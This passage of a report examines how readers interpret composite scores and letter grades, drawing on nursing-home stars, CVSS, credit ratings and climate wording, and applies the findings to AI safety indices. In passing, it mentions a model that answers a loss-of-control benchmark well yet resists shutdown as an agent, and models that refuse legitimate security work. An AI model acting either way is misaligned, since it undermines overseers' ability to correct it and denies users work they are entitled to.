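This is good evidence that stars influence families because homes just above and just below a threshold have almost the same inspection results. That similarity also means a family shown both ranks would have had little reason to prefer one home to the other. A family that sees only the stars sensibly chooses the home with more of them, since four-star homes do better on average, but the detail would not have supported that choice. If buyers of AI systems behave the same way, a company whose score rises just past a grade boundary will gain customers that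 an equal improvement within a grade would not have brought.

Doctors and hospital discharge planners often help families choose a nursing home by suggesting some. In a 2004 survey cited by Perraillon and colleagues, 28% of discharge planners used Nursing Home Compare in their work, before it had star ratings. Planners are more like a company's purchasing staff than families are, because they choose repeatedly for other people, but neither study separates their choices from those of residents and relatives.

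### Experiments with less information

Psychologists had predicted that shorter reports would work better. In *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett review evidence that people can use only a few variables in making a decision, although consumers often ask for more information.

Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007), in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, ran three experiments on whether simpler information helps people choose a hospital. The participants were a convenience sample of 303 working-age adults, according to a conference abstract by Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006). In one design, each participant saw three hospitals with either five facts about each, all on cost and quality, or nine facts, some unrelated to quality. Participants who saw five facts were more likely to choose the highest-quality hospital, which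 was also the most expensive.

The later experiment by Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (*Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, 2012) found almost no benefit from giving people fewer facts. The researchers showed 414 Dutch adults 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about three hospitals that perform hip and knee operations. Average scores on five comprehension questions were 4.0, 3.8, 3.9 and 4.1, and between 97% and 99% of each group chose the best hospital. After adjusting for age, education and skills, the researchers found slightly worse comprehension with seven facts than with three, but no such difference with 11 or 15. Age and literacy mattered more than the amount of information.

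The two results are compatible, because the tasks differed in difficulty. One of the Dutch hospitals was at least as good as the others on everything the researchers counted, so nobody had to trade one advantage for another. In the American experiment, people had to decide whether better care was worth a higher price. Choosing an AI supplier is usually more like the American task, since the safest model may cost more or refuse more of a company's ordinary requests.

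Neither experiment tested a composite score, however, because the shorter lists left facts out rather than combining them. Healthcare Innovation's *Considering the Confused Healthcare Consumer*, an interview with a researcher who studied how people choose health insurance, describes a closer test. Participants were 14% more likely to pick the plan that offered good value when they saw one summary of its costs instead of five separate figures. Placing the quality information beside the costs, instead of above them, had about the same effect (15%). The researcher also warned that a page with five cost figures leads people to think cost is important. A long list therefore in effect weights each subject by its number of items, so it isn't a neutral alternative to a composite.

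Letter grades have also helped people with a simple task. Boston University's *When Is More Information Actually Helpful* describes research on Nutri-Score, a one-letter summary of how nutritious a food is. The letter helped shoppers identify the healthier options and didn't change their views of taste, price or how filling the food was.

### Why simple sums predict well

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a reason to doubt that executives need summaries less than patients do, even though executives have more experience and more help. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared people's predictions with those of linear models, which are weighted sums, using the same information. A *proper* linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes, while an *improper* one sets them some other way, such as making them all equal.

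The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with what later happened.

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tried on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients (29 clinical psychologists) | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students (80 Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades of graduate students (41 Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
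| Later staff ratings of graduate students (an admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all four rows and better than the fitted weights in three, because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to fit them. The judges in the two middle rows were students, but professionals did no better against simple rules. Dawes also describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave 80%, and only nine of the officers did better.

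Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' recorded observations did predict survival.

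This is the best argument for a composite AI safety score. A director who refuses to use one combines whatever she remembers of the 37 indicators in her head, and people do this badly. The argument also applies to organisations that produce scores, such as the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers combine the indicators within each domain by judgement, much as the doctors did.

The argument has conditions, though, and AI safety scores meet them only in part. Each indicator must really be related to the outcome, and a higher value must point the same way whatever the other indicators show. The builder also has to put the indicators on a common scale before adding them, and they shouldn't be negatively correlated. If X and Y are two standardised indicators with correlation r, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of

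(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r)

If the two indicators are uncorrelated (r = 0), the two composites correlate at 0.80, the figure Dawes gives, and if r = 0.5 they correlate at 0.93. In both cases, two builders who disagree about which indicator deserves double weight will rank things in much the same order. If r = −0.7, the composites correlate at only 0.23. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of roughly −0.7 between benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests and the one that rewards answering harmless ones, so the choice of weights decides most of the ranking in a composite of those two properties.

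All the comparisons in the table also have an outcome that shows who was right. None of the AI indices described so far sets its weights by such an outcome, and the disasters that matter most are too rare to provide one. Dawes thought sums were still worth using where nobody can measure the outcome, and he gives the example of Denver's police, who wanted a new bullet. Officials could not agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the danger of serious injury and harm to bystanders. Two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each point, then weighted the points equally, and all parties accepted the winning bullet. But that bullet was both better than the existing one at stopping attackers and less likely to cause injury, so the officials could see it was an improvement without trusting the weights. AI buyers will often have no option that improves on every point.

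An outcome is a fair test of a score only if the people judging the outcome don't know the score. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells Dawes's best-known example, which predicts a couple's happiness from how often they make love minus how often they argue. The correlation with happiness was 0.40 in one study and 0.81 in another, but in the second study the couples rated their happiness after keeping count, and one woman decided to divorce when she saw her total. A panel that had already read a company's safety grade could be similarly influenced when judging how safe the company had turned out to be.

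### When coarse grades tell the public more

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that rounding a score to a letter or a pass mark can leave readers better informed when firms can decide whether to be rated, even though rounding discards information.

Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each firm knows its own quality, and buyers can learn it only from a certifier. Applying costs a firm as much as it would gain from a 40-point rise in buyers' estimate of its quality. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms at 80 or above apply. Buyers assume an uncertified firm has the average quality of those that stay out, which is 40. Certification would therefore raise their estimate of a firm at 80 by 40 points, just enough to cover the cost, but a firm at 70 would gain only 30 points and lose money by applying.

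If the certifier reports only whether a firm has passed a threshold of 50, buyers assume that a certified firm is at 75 and an uncertified one at 25. Passing raises buyers' estimate of a firm by 50 points, so all firms above 50 apply, including mediocre ones that would not have applied for an exact score. A mixed scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading, does better still by giving a plain pass to firms between 40 and 80 and exact scores to those above 80.

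| Scheme | Firms that apply | Typical error in buyers' estimates (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No certification | None | 29 points |
| Exact scores | 80 and above | 21 points |
| Pass or fail at 50 | Above 50 | 14 points |
| Pass from 40, exact from 80 | Above 40 | 10 points |

The advantage of a simple pass mark depends on the cost of applying. In this example, exact scores do better once that cost falls below about 31 points. Firms with quality above the low 60s then apply, and knowing their exact quality makes up for knowing less about the rest. If applying is compulsory, the reason for coarse grades disappears. Harbaugh and Rasmusen tested this on environmental labels in OECD countries. Only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades.

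In *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026) recruited 926 American adults to act as managers and set wages for people who had taken a maths test. Every candidate had a grade, but some managers saw grades on a nine-step scale and others on a three-step scale. Managers who saw the coarser grades relied more on their existing beliefs about the candidates, and their wage offers were further from the candidates' true ability. A buyer who sees only a B may similarly rely on the supplier's reputation.

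The Future of Life Institute grades companies mainly from public evidence, and anyone with access to a public model can test that model. The case for coarse grades is therefore weak for the scores readers are most likely to see. The case is much stronger for voluntary safety certificates and for tests of unreleased models, which a company has to permit.

Coarse grades can also arise from motives other than serving the public. In *Information reliability and welfare*, Goel and Thakor model a credit rating agency that cares about the firms it rates as well as investors, and so has a reason to inflate the firms' ratings. Broad categories arise because they limit this inflation, and they may leave people worse off overall. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor also trace coarse ratings to the agencies' interest in revenue, but find that they may still benefit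 society. A reader can't tell from a letter grade alone which motive produced it.

### Different values, different stars

People can easily follow a summary and still choose something that doesn't match their own priorities, because its weights reflect someone else's. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star*, measured how much this matters for nursing homes. Medicare relies on expert panels to weight its indicators. The researchers instead surveyed 4,310 people, nine in ten of them relatives of residents, about how much further they would travel for better care. Respondents were typically asked whether they would accept an extra 30 minutes of travel if 10% fewer residents had pressure ulcers. The researchers used the answers to calculate a weight for each indicator.

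The researchers then rated 10,676 homes twice from the same seven indicators, once with Medicare's method and once with the consumers' weights. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.65. Their weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mukamel and colleagues conclude that the rankings coincide about half the time. In their cross-tabulation of overall ratings, 42% of homes got the same number of stars both ways, 41% got ratings one star apart, and the rest got ratings two or more stars apart.

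A family looking for a top home would do better than those averages suggest. Of the homes with five stars under Medicare's method, 63% also got five under the consumers' weights, but about one in eight got three or fewer. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in the formulas rather than in values, since Medicare adds and subtracts stars while the consumer rating is a weighted sum.

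Disagreement grows when people use their own priorities instead of an average consumer's. In earlier work that Mukamel and colleagues cite, people's personal composites matched the five-star system's choice of home only a third of the time. These findings show that "the best home" depends heavily on who sets the weights. They don't show that the experts were wrong, since a clinician may understand better than a relative how serious a pressure ulcer is. The best AI supplier is also likely to depend heavily on who sets the weights, since a bank and a school have even less in common than two families.

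A star rating can also hide disagreement within the evidence it combines. The inspection rating for nursing homes covers both routine inspections and investigations of complaints, which often come from residents or relatives. Peterson and Bowblis (2023), in *Assessment of Consumer Complaint Investigation Scores, Recertification Survey Scores, and Overall Nursing*, rated 15,499 homes separately on each. Only 30.9% got the same number of stars on both, compared with about 19% expected by chance. Complaints accounted for just 2.3 of the average home's 44.7 penalty points. The combined rating matched the routine inspection rating in nearly two-thirds of homes, but matched the complaint rating in fewer than half. More than half of the homes with the worst complaint rating had a better rating for routine inspections.

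### What the homes reported about themselves

Higher star ratings attract residents, so homes have a reason to seek them. In the original system, homes supplied much of the data themselves, reporting their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection and how many residents had suffered various kinds of harm. Perraillon and colleagues note that Medicare did little or nothing to verify these figures, and that it gave inspections the largest role partly for that reason. The self-reported data still mattered, since moving from the worst clinical rating to the best could add two stars to a home's total.

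The share of nursing homes with five stars overall grew from 12% in December 2008 (Perraillon and colleagues) to 28% in late 2017 (Mukamel and colleagues). Medicare gives five inspection stars to only about the best tenth of homes in each state, so the increase must have come from staffing and clinical measures. By 2017, nearly half of all homes had five stars for clinical measures.

Some of that could be real improvement, but the homes' reports were also inaccurate. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites two studies that found substantial nationwide underreporting on at least some of the clinical measures. A home that leaves out some of its residents' injuries looks safer and may get an extra star. Medicare now takes staffing figures from payroll records, but the homes still report the data for most clinical measures themselves.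 AI companies likewise supply some of the evidence outsiders use to grade them, and there is no equivalent of payroll records to check it against.

Evidence on whether homes with more stars give better care is mixed. Kwon and Bowblis (2023), in *How Is the Nursing Home Quality of Care Aligned With the Quality*, found that among 701 homes in Ohio, those with more satisfied residents were more likely to have four or five stars. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings and the Variation in Potentially Preventable Emergency* found that the stars were only weakly associated with avoidable hospital admissions and emergency visits. *Demystifying Quality Metrics and Unveiling the True Measure of Quality of Care* calls the stars an unreliable performance measure, because they hardly distinguish homes once the analysis accounts for the underlying clinical measures. That test seems too strict, since a summary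 isn't meant to contain more information than its parts. Before the stars existed, Phillips, Hawes and colleagues (2007), in *Where should Momma go*, argued that such systems are better at identifying bad homes than good ones. If so, the 8% loss for one-star homes probably does more good than the gain for five-star homes.

### Following stars and understanding them

The admissions studies show that readers respond to stars but can't show that readers understand them, because a family that understood how Medicare calculates the rating would have made the same choice as one that simply counted stars. Werner and colleagues suggest only that summaries "may" increase comprehension. Perraillon and colleagues state that their results would hold whether or not the stars reflected the quality of care.

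The experiments tested comprehension only in a limited way. Zwijnenberg and colleagues asked questions such as which hospital had procedures to prevent thrombosis, while the answer was still on the screen. A participant could answer all five questions correctly without knowing how uncertain the figures were or what they left out, and an accurate understanding of a score includes both. The Nutri-Score research comes closer to testing that understanding, because its participants had to grasp what the letter measured and avoid reading other qualities into it.

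A woman choosing a nursing home for her mother may protect her well by avoiding every one-star home, even without any of this knowledge, because inspectors visit each home about once a year and record their findings in a common format. A buyer who relies on an AI safety grade in the same way is trusting that someone has done comparable work.

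## What readers infer from a score and its label

Unlike a family following a star rating, a director who has to defend a decision about AI needs to understand the score behind it. Few researchers have asked readers of AI safety scores what they think the scores mean, and those who have mostly accepted the answers without testing whether the readers understood the scores.

### What readers say they understand

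Emmerson and colleagues let 21 volunteers explore EuroSafeAI's dashboard however they liked, then asked how far they agreed with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven of the statements, shortened, were:

| Statement | Average | Rated it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear whether a higher score is better | 4.62 | 20 |
| I understand what the score represents | 4.33 | 20 |
| I can tell whether I'm seeing an average or a worst case | 4.19 | 17 |
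| I understand how that choice can change how one reads a ranking | 3.76 | 14 |
| The dashboard makes clear that one score can't show an organisation is safe | 3.67 | 12 |
| I can tell missing measurements from poor performance | 3.62 | 12 |
| I understand what the score does not represent | 3.24 | 10 |

The high figures are weak evidence because the volunteers were a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit) and nobody checked whether they were right. Emmerson and colleagues treat the answers only as evidence of perceived understanding. All 13 statements were favourable to the dashboard, so any volunteers who tend to agree with statements would have raised every figure.

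The gap between 20 and 10 is more reliable than either number, because the same people rated both statements and a general tendency to agree would have raised both. At least ten volunteers felt they knew what the score represents but not what it leaves out, and at most one felt the opposite. If the two statements were equally easy to agree with, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The result is small and only measures what readers felt they knew, but understanding a score accurately includes knowing what it leaves out, and half of these readers didn't claim to know that.

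Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, came closer to testing what readers can do. They gave 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the American public either a full impact report on a proposed AI system or a short card listing its main benefits, risks and safeguards. They then asked each person to write an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished sooner and wrote better emails. But the card describes the risks in words, so this is evidence for short summaries rather than composite scores, and a reader can write a good email without noticing what the card omits. Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which non-experts found short fact sheets about AI models easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less.

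Interviews can reveal misreadings that a rating scale misses. *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes 16 interviews about prototype labels for image-recognition models. Each label was designed to look like an EU energy label and combined accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use into one coloured rating. Eleven of the interviewees had trained AI models, yet the researchers counted 20 remarks showing confusion about how the parts made up the overall rating and 14 about the colours and relative scoring. One of the most experienced interviewees asked how much accuracy counted relative to power use. A cloud engineer asked what green meant for him.

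The labels also changed what people talked about. Once interviewees had seen energy use on the label, they mentioned it as often as accuracy, and the researchers found them more attentive to resources than earlier in the interview. If the same happens with safety scores, a buyer may treat the domains on a scorecard as the list of things worth checking.

Most other research on AI labels measures trust, and the results conflict. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites one study in which certification labels had no effect on trust, while *Bridging the Communication Gap* also cites one in which labels raised it. A possible explanation is that labels raise trust in systems people trust only moderately and do little for those they already trust. None of these results shows that readers understood the labels, and a label that raised trust without informing anyone would be worse than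 no label.

### Taking a score for something broader

Software security has much better evidence about how people use a score, because its main scoring system is old and widely used. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a formula converts the answers into a base score. The base score measures only severity. A company's risk also depends on whether anyone is attacking the flaw and on what the affected machine does.

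FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, included the heading "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk" in its *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats that nobody should use the base score alone to assess risk.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who score vulnerabilities with CVSS at work. Most respondents (83%) used it to determine severity, 59% to decide what to fix first and 56% as part of a risk assessment. CVSS can properly be part of a risk assessment, since FIRST objects only to using the base score alone. But only 55% used the optional scores that adjust for a company's own systems and for changes over time, while 70% wanted some such adjustment. We can't tell from the survey how many of the rest corrected for risk in some other way. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier critics who say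 that companies often use the base score directly as a risk rating.

Severity scores are poor predictors of attacks. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) describes an analysis of about 132,000 scored vulnerabilities that found no clear correlation between a flaw's severity and the likelihood that attackers will use it. A company that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first will therefore spend much of its time on flaws nobody is exploiting.

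Adding a second score helps less than one might hope. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared it with CVSS and two other systems on the same Microsoft vulnerabilities. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, the set contained 600 flaws, and only 19.9% of those that attackers later exploited had ever scored above 0.5 on EPSS. More than 22% had no EPSS score before the attacks began. A probability of 0.5 within a month is a high threshold, but a manager who took a lower score to mean "safe to leave" would have been wrong about most of the flaws that attackers exploited.

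Assessors don't even agree on severity. Wunder and colleagues asked 97 of their participants to score a flaw that lets an attacker store malicious code on a website, where it runs in visitors' browsers. Only 58% said that a user has to do something for the attack to work, and about 60% said that the damage stays within the flawed component. FIRST's examples support the first answer and contradict the second. If the other six answers are fixed at typical values for such a flaw, the CVSS formula gives these scores:

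| | Damage stays within the component | Damage spreads beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| A user has to act | 5.4 (Medium) | 6.1 (Medium) |
| No user has to act | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.2 (High) |

Two honest disagreements about one flaw can therefore change its score by 1.8 points and move it into another severity band. People also disagree with their own earlier assessments. When 59 of the participants reassessed two vulnerabilities each nine months later, 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 individual assessments, 51 changed.

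FIRST's written definitions seem to help assessors who consult them. Those who consulted the documentation while scoring did about 0.4 standard deviations better than those who didn't, while years of experience with CVSS made no difference. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to open a manual. About 30% of the participants had never read the documentation, and only about a quarter used it when scoring. The documentation already included a warning against reading severity as risk when Wunder and colleagues ran their survey, but over half of the participants were using CVSS in risk assessments. Version 4.0 puts part of that warning in the name by calling the base score "CVSS-B" to show which groups of questions it includes. The name seems a better place for the warning, but none of these studies tests the change.

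Readers may also assume that an AI safety score measures everything its label describes. EuroSafeAI's dashboard describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to direct, correct or shut down a model. The score for that category comes from a single benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions test whether the model seeks power, resources or its own survival, and whether it would cooperate with other AI systems against people. A model could answer every question well and still resist a shutdown when running as an agent. A reader who sees only Anthropic's B+ for loss of control can't tell what was tested, because the dashboard's one-sentence description of each benchmark appears only when the reader expands the category.

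The cyber category can mislead buyers because it grades models on refusing to help with attacks. The dashboard also shows an ungraded test of legitimate security questions that a model should answer. On that test, the nine companies rank in nearly the exact reverse of their overall order, with Mistral, last overall, scoring 98.8 and Anthropic, first overall, scoring 54.6. Emmerson and colleagues have a good reason to leave the test out of a score for systemic risk, since answering such questions doesn't make a model less dangerous. But a bank that used the cyber grade to choose an assistant for its security team could end up with one that refuses much of the team's work.

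### Giving words a private meaning

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, defines its probability words numerically. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences using such words conveyed (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, 2014). Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the definitions allow. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the scientists intended, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one.

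The position of the definition made a large difference. In an earlier American experiment, *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people misread the words even when they could consult the panel's definitions. Their estimates moved closer to the intended values when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The 2014 study found the same improvement across its samples. This remedy has the broadest support of any for misread labels, though some readers still gave estimates outside the printed range.

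Readers can respond differently to a score when a number replaces the word. In *Same Score, Different Message*, Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) tested 211 people who had reported for jury duty in the United States. Each read about a sex offender with a low or a high score on the Static-99R, a checklist for predicting reoffending. The researchers expressed the score as a category such as "high risk", as a comparison with other offenders, or as the percentage of similar offenders who had reoffended. People who saw the category rated the high scorer as more dangerous than the low scorer, while people who saw either kind of statistic did not. The category also led people to rate the high scorer as much more dangerous than the statistics did. The word "high" doesn't specify a probability, so each person had to supply one.

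Specialists also give defined words their everyday sense. In CVSS, "availability" refers to whether the affected component keeps running, not whether data is available. When Wunder and colleagues asked about this, 57% of their professional users included data and 38% chose the correct definition. On the labels in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, "robustness" meant resistance to inputs deliberately altered to fool the model. One interviewee, who worked for an IT company, took it to mean that the model "hallucinates very little". If he had explained the label that way to a customer, the customer could have bought the model for its low hallucination rate, which nobody had measured.

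A safety grade needs a range beside it, as "very likely" does, but the range has to refer to something outside the grading scale. The Future of Life Institute prints a grade-point scale beside its scorecard, but readers can't learn from it what a company with a 3.0 does that a company with a 2.0 doesn't. They could judge a range such as "breaks the rules on 1% to 3% of test prompts". For a panel's opinion of a company's governance, whoever builds the score would have to replace the range with a sentence, such as "publishes a whistleblowing policy, but no outside body checks it".

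### Assuming a grade means the same everywhere

Credit ratings show how expensive this assumption can be. A rating agency gives a bond a letter grade for the likelihood that investors will get their money back, and the agencies used the same letters for ordinary corporate bonds and for structured securities, which bundle many loans together and sell claims on the bundle. Moody's figures, which Bloomberg published in May 2007, compared the two for Baa, the lowest of the agency's investment grades:

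| Securities rated Baa by Moody's | Period | Average share defaulting within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | 1983 to 2005 | 2.2% |
| Collateralised debt obligations (a kind of structured security) | 1993 to 2005 | 24% |

The same letters thus covered default rates that differed by a factor of about 11, before the worst of the financial crisis. The top grade also proved unreliable. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that agencies eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006. Although a downgrade isn't a default, investors buy triple-A securities because they expect to avoid both.

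Not everyone who bought these securities misread the ratings. Structured securities often paid more interest than corporate bonds with the same rating, so many buyers must have suspected that the risks differed. Some had a reason not to care, because regulators and investment mandates set limits by letter grade, whatever the type of security. A rule for purchasing AI systems, such as "nothing below a B", would work in the same way. A buyer could follow it perfectly and still take on very different risks from one B to the next.

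The agency published the default rates in its research but didn't include them in the rating. Since 2009, European law has required agencies to add a symbol, usually "(sf)", to ratings of structured products. The symbol shows investors that the letter belongs to a different group, but not how often securities in that group default, and it seems unlikely to correct an error of that size by itself.

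The same label can mean different things even within one scoring system. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the severity bands for each version of CVSS. In version 2.0, "High" covers scores from 7.0 to 10.0. In versions 3 and 4, it stops at 8.9, and scores from 9.0 up are "Critical". Wunder and colleagues found that 13% of their participants still used version 2.0 for some work, often because a customer asked for it. In a report that mixes versions, a flaw rated "High" could be in the most severe band or the one below it. A careful reader can spot the problem in the database, which shows the numerical ranges side by side, but a summary for the board is likely to include only the label.

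Readers of AI grades have less help with this problem. Google DeepMind's two C grades, one from EuroSafeAI and one from the institute, describe different things. The two scales differ even at the bottom, where EuroSafeAI has an F+ and an F- and the institute has only an F. Nobody has published an equivalent of Moody's default table for AI, which would show how often companies or models with a given grade later caused serious incidents. Without one, readers can compare how two grades are defined but not what they predict.

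### Taking precision for accuracy

In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) tested what people infer from the units in an estimate. People expected a project estimate to be more accurate when it was given as 365 days rather than one year, although the two are equal. They also thought products were more likely to perform as promised when the promise was stated in finer units, and chose products accordingly. The inference is sensible in ordinary conversation, where people do not normally give a figure in days unless they know it that precisely. People did not draw this inference when they had reason to doubt that the speaker was following the usual rules of helpful conversation.

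A formula can give a score to any number of decimal places, however poor the judgements behind it. CVSS scores have one decimal place, so a reader may take 6.1 and 6.5 to be different results, but the assessors in Wunder and colleagues' study disagreed by enough to move a score from 5.4 to 7.2. One participant admitted choosing an obviously wrong answer about how attackers reach a flaw because he wanted the total to be Low. The published score would look the same as one from an assessor who had answered all eight questions honestly. Another participant called CVSS a "veneer of objectivity" for the scorer's own opinion.

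The institute publishes its overall scores to two decimals, and some articles for managers repeat both decimals. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, and adds that OpenAI led the risk assessment domain with 2.54. These figures are somewhat useful, since the 2.54 lets readers place OpenAI within a domain where the top three companies all have a C+. But the reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's lead is meaningful.

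Zhang and Schwarz's result suggests that explaining where a number comes from could weaken the false impression by giving readers a reason not to treat the decimals as a sign of knowledge. But they tested doubts about the speaker, not a printed margin of error, so their experiments can't show whether "2.66, give or take 0.3" would work. The climate experiments give some reason to think ranges help, but those ranges defined a word. A margin of error has to make readers trust a number less, which may be harder.

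### Which caveats reached the press

Journalists decide which explanations readers see alongside a grade. In the report on its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little, that its benchmarks probably understate the harm AI is causing now, and that the reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. Four accounts of the index vary widely in how much of this they include: Axios, eWeek, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, and eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, a story from the news agency AFP.

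| Caveat in the institute's report | Axios | eWeek | eNCA | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is mostly public or comes from the companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| The evidence ends on 3 June 2026 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewers' backgrounds shape the grades | Yes | No | No | No |
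| The institute has to take official statements as true | No | No | No | No |
| Benchmarks probably understate current harm | No | No | No | No |
| Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators | No | No | No | No |

All four articles named the source of the evidence, but none mentioned that the institute couldn't check it. Similarly, EuroSafeAI's volunteers were much surer of what a score represents than of what it doesn't. Four articles are too few to describe the press as a whole, and they show only what readers could have learned, not what they concluded.

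Axios gave the most detail about the reviewers, reporting that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. It also printed Mistral's objection that the method penalises developers who release their models for others to modify. Axios readers could therefore discount the grades for possible bias, while eWeek readers learned that the grades are averages of expert opinion but not who the experts were.

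Press coverage misreported some of the results. The eNCA story swaps two companies, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, although it says earlier that DeepSeek came just behind xAI, which was seventh. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East makes the same mistake a few paragraphs after printing DeepSeek's F and its score of 0.47, so having the exact score didn't prevent the error. A manager comparing the two suppliers could conclude that DeepSeek scored higher. The eNCA story also says that all nine companies are failing on existential safety. That is a fair description of the panel's opinion, since it called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate", but it misstates the grades, because three of the companies got a D or a D+.

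Two articles misdescribed what the index measures, one too narrowly and the other too broadly. The headline of Kulp's article on the previous edition calls it "an existential safety index", though existential safety is only one of its six domains. Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opens by describing Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world" according to independent experts, and contrasts that description with a report linking the company's technology to a missile strike on a school. But the experts did not call any company the safest in the world; they graded the practices of nine companies and gave the best a C+.

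The Future of Life Institute's wording made it easy to read a grade for a company's conduct as a measure of safety. The institute's two-page summary says that the index evaluates "how responsibly" companies are approaching the risks, while the full report says that Mistral came "dead last on safety". eWeek needed only one sentence of a three-minute article to warn that the grades don't certify models, so lack of space can't explain why the other outlets left the warning out.

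## How managers and officials use summary measures

Executives might avoid the mistakes other readers make because they have more experience, are often good with numbers and have to answer for their decisions. Skill with numbers may not protect them, since highly numerate people showed the strongest bias towards changing a risk's colour. Several experiments with managers, management students and officials test whether experience and accountability help, but only one of these experiments concerns AI.

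### Managers and an AI risk score

*The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making* (Domin and Klawitter, 2025) came closest to testing how a company director would use an AI safety score. The researchers recruited 955 people with business management experience through the online platform Prolific. About half were 40 or younger, and the study didn't select for seniority, so the results are about managers in general rather than executives.

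Participants imagined deciding whether to let a client use an AI system in which their company had already invested a lot of time and money. Some read that the system had "too much ethical risk" and that company policy ruled out such systems. Others read that it had an AI risk score of 25% and that company policy ruled out anything above 20%. Participants rated how likely they were to release the system, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). Those who read the words averaged 4.65 and those who saw the score averaged 3.87, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

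Domin and Klawitter conclude that a risk score can make an unethical decision less likely. Their experiment suggests that managers find a number above a limit harder to argue with than a vague phrase, but participants who saw the number also saw an exact limit, so either could have caused the effect. Participants complied with the 25% score even though they were told only that it represented "potential ethical risk". Such compliance is useful if the score is sound but dangerous if it isn't. No participant saw the evidence behind the score, so the experiment didn't test whether managers decide better with a summary than with the detail.

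Some of the follow-up answers count against relying on the score alone. They suggest that managers care what a risk score is made of, which a single percentage doesn't show. Participants considered a second system, also scored at 25%, and then learned what kind of ethical concern it raised. Among the 277 who had not been told what the system was for, average willingness to release it was 2.70 if the concern was human rights and fairness, and 3.49 if it was transparency. That gap is as large as the effect of replacing the words with a score. Domin and Klawitter didn't test it for statistical significance, because they were comparing uses of AI rather than types of concern.

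Participants also gave the main reason for their decision. Of the 818 who had seen the score, 32% said they needed more context to decide against release. Another 25% said the score was close enough to the company's limit, although it exceeded the limit by a quarter.

### Comparing two divisions

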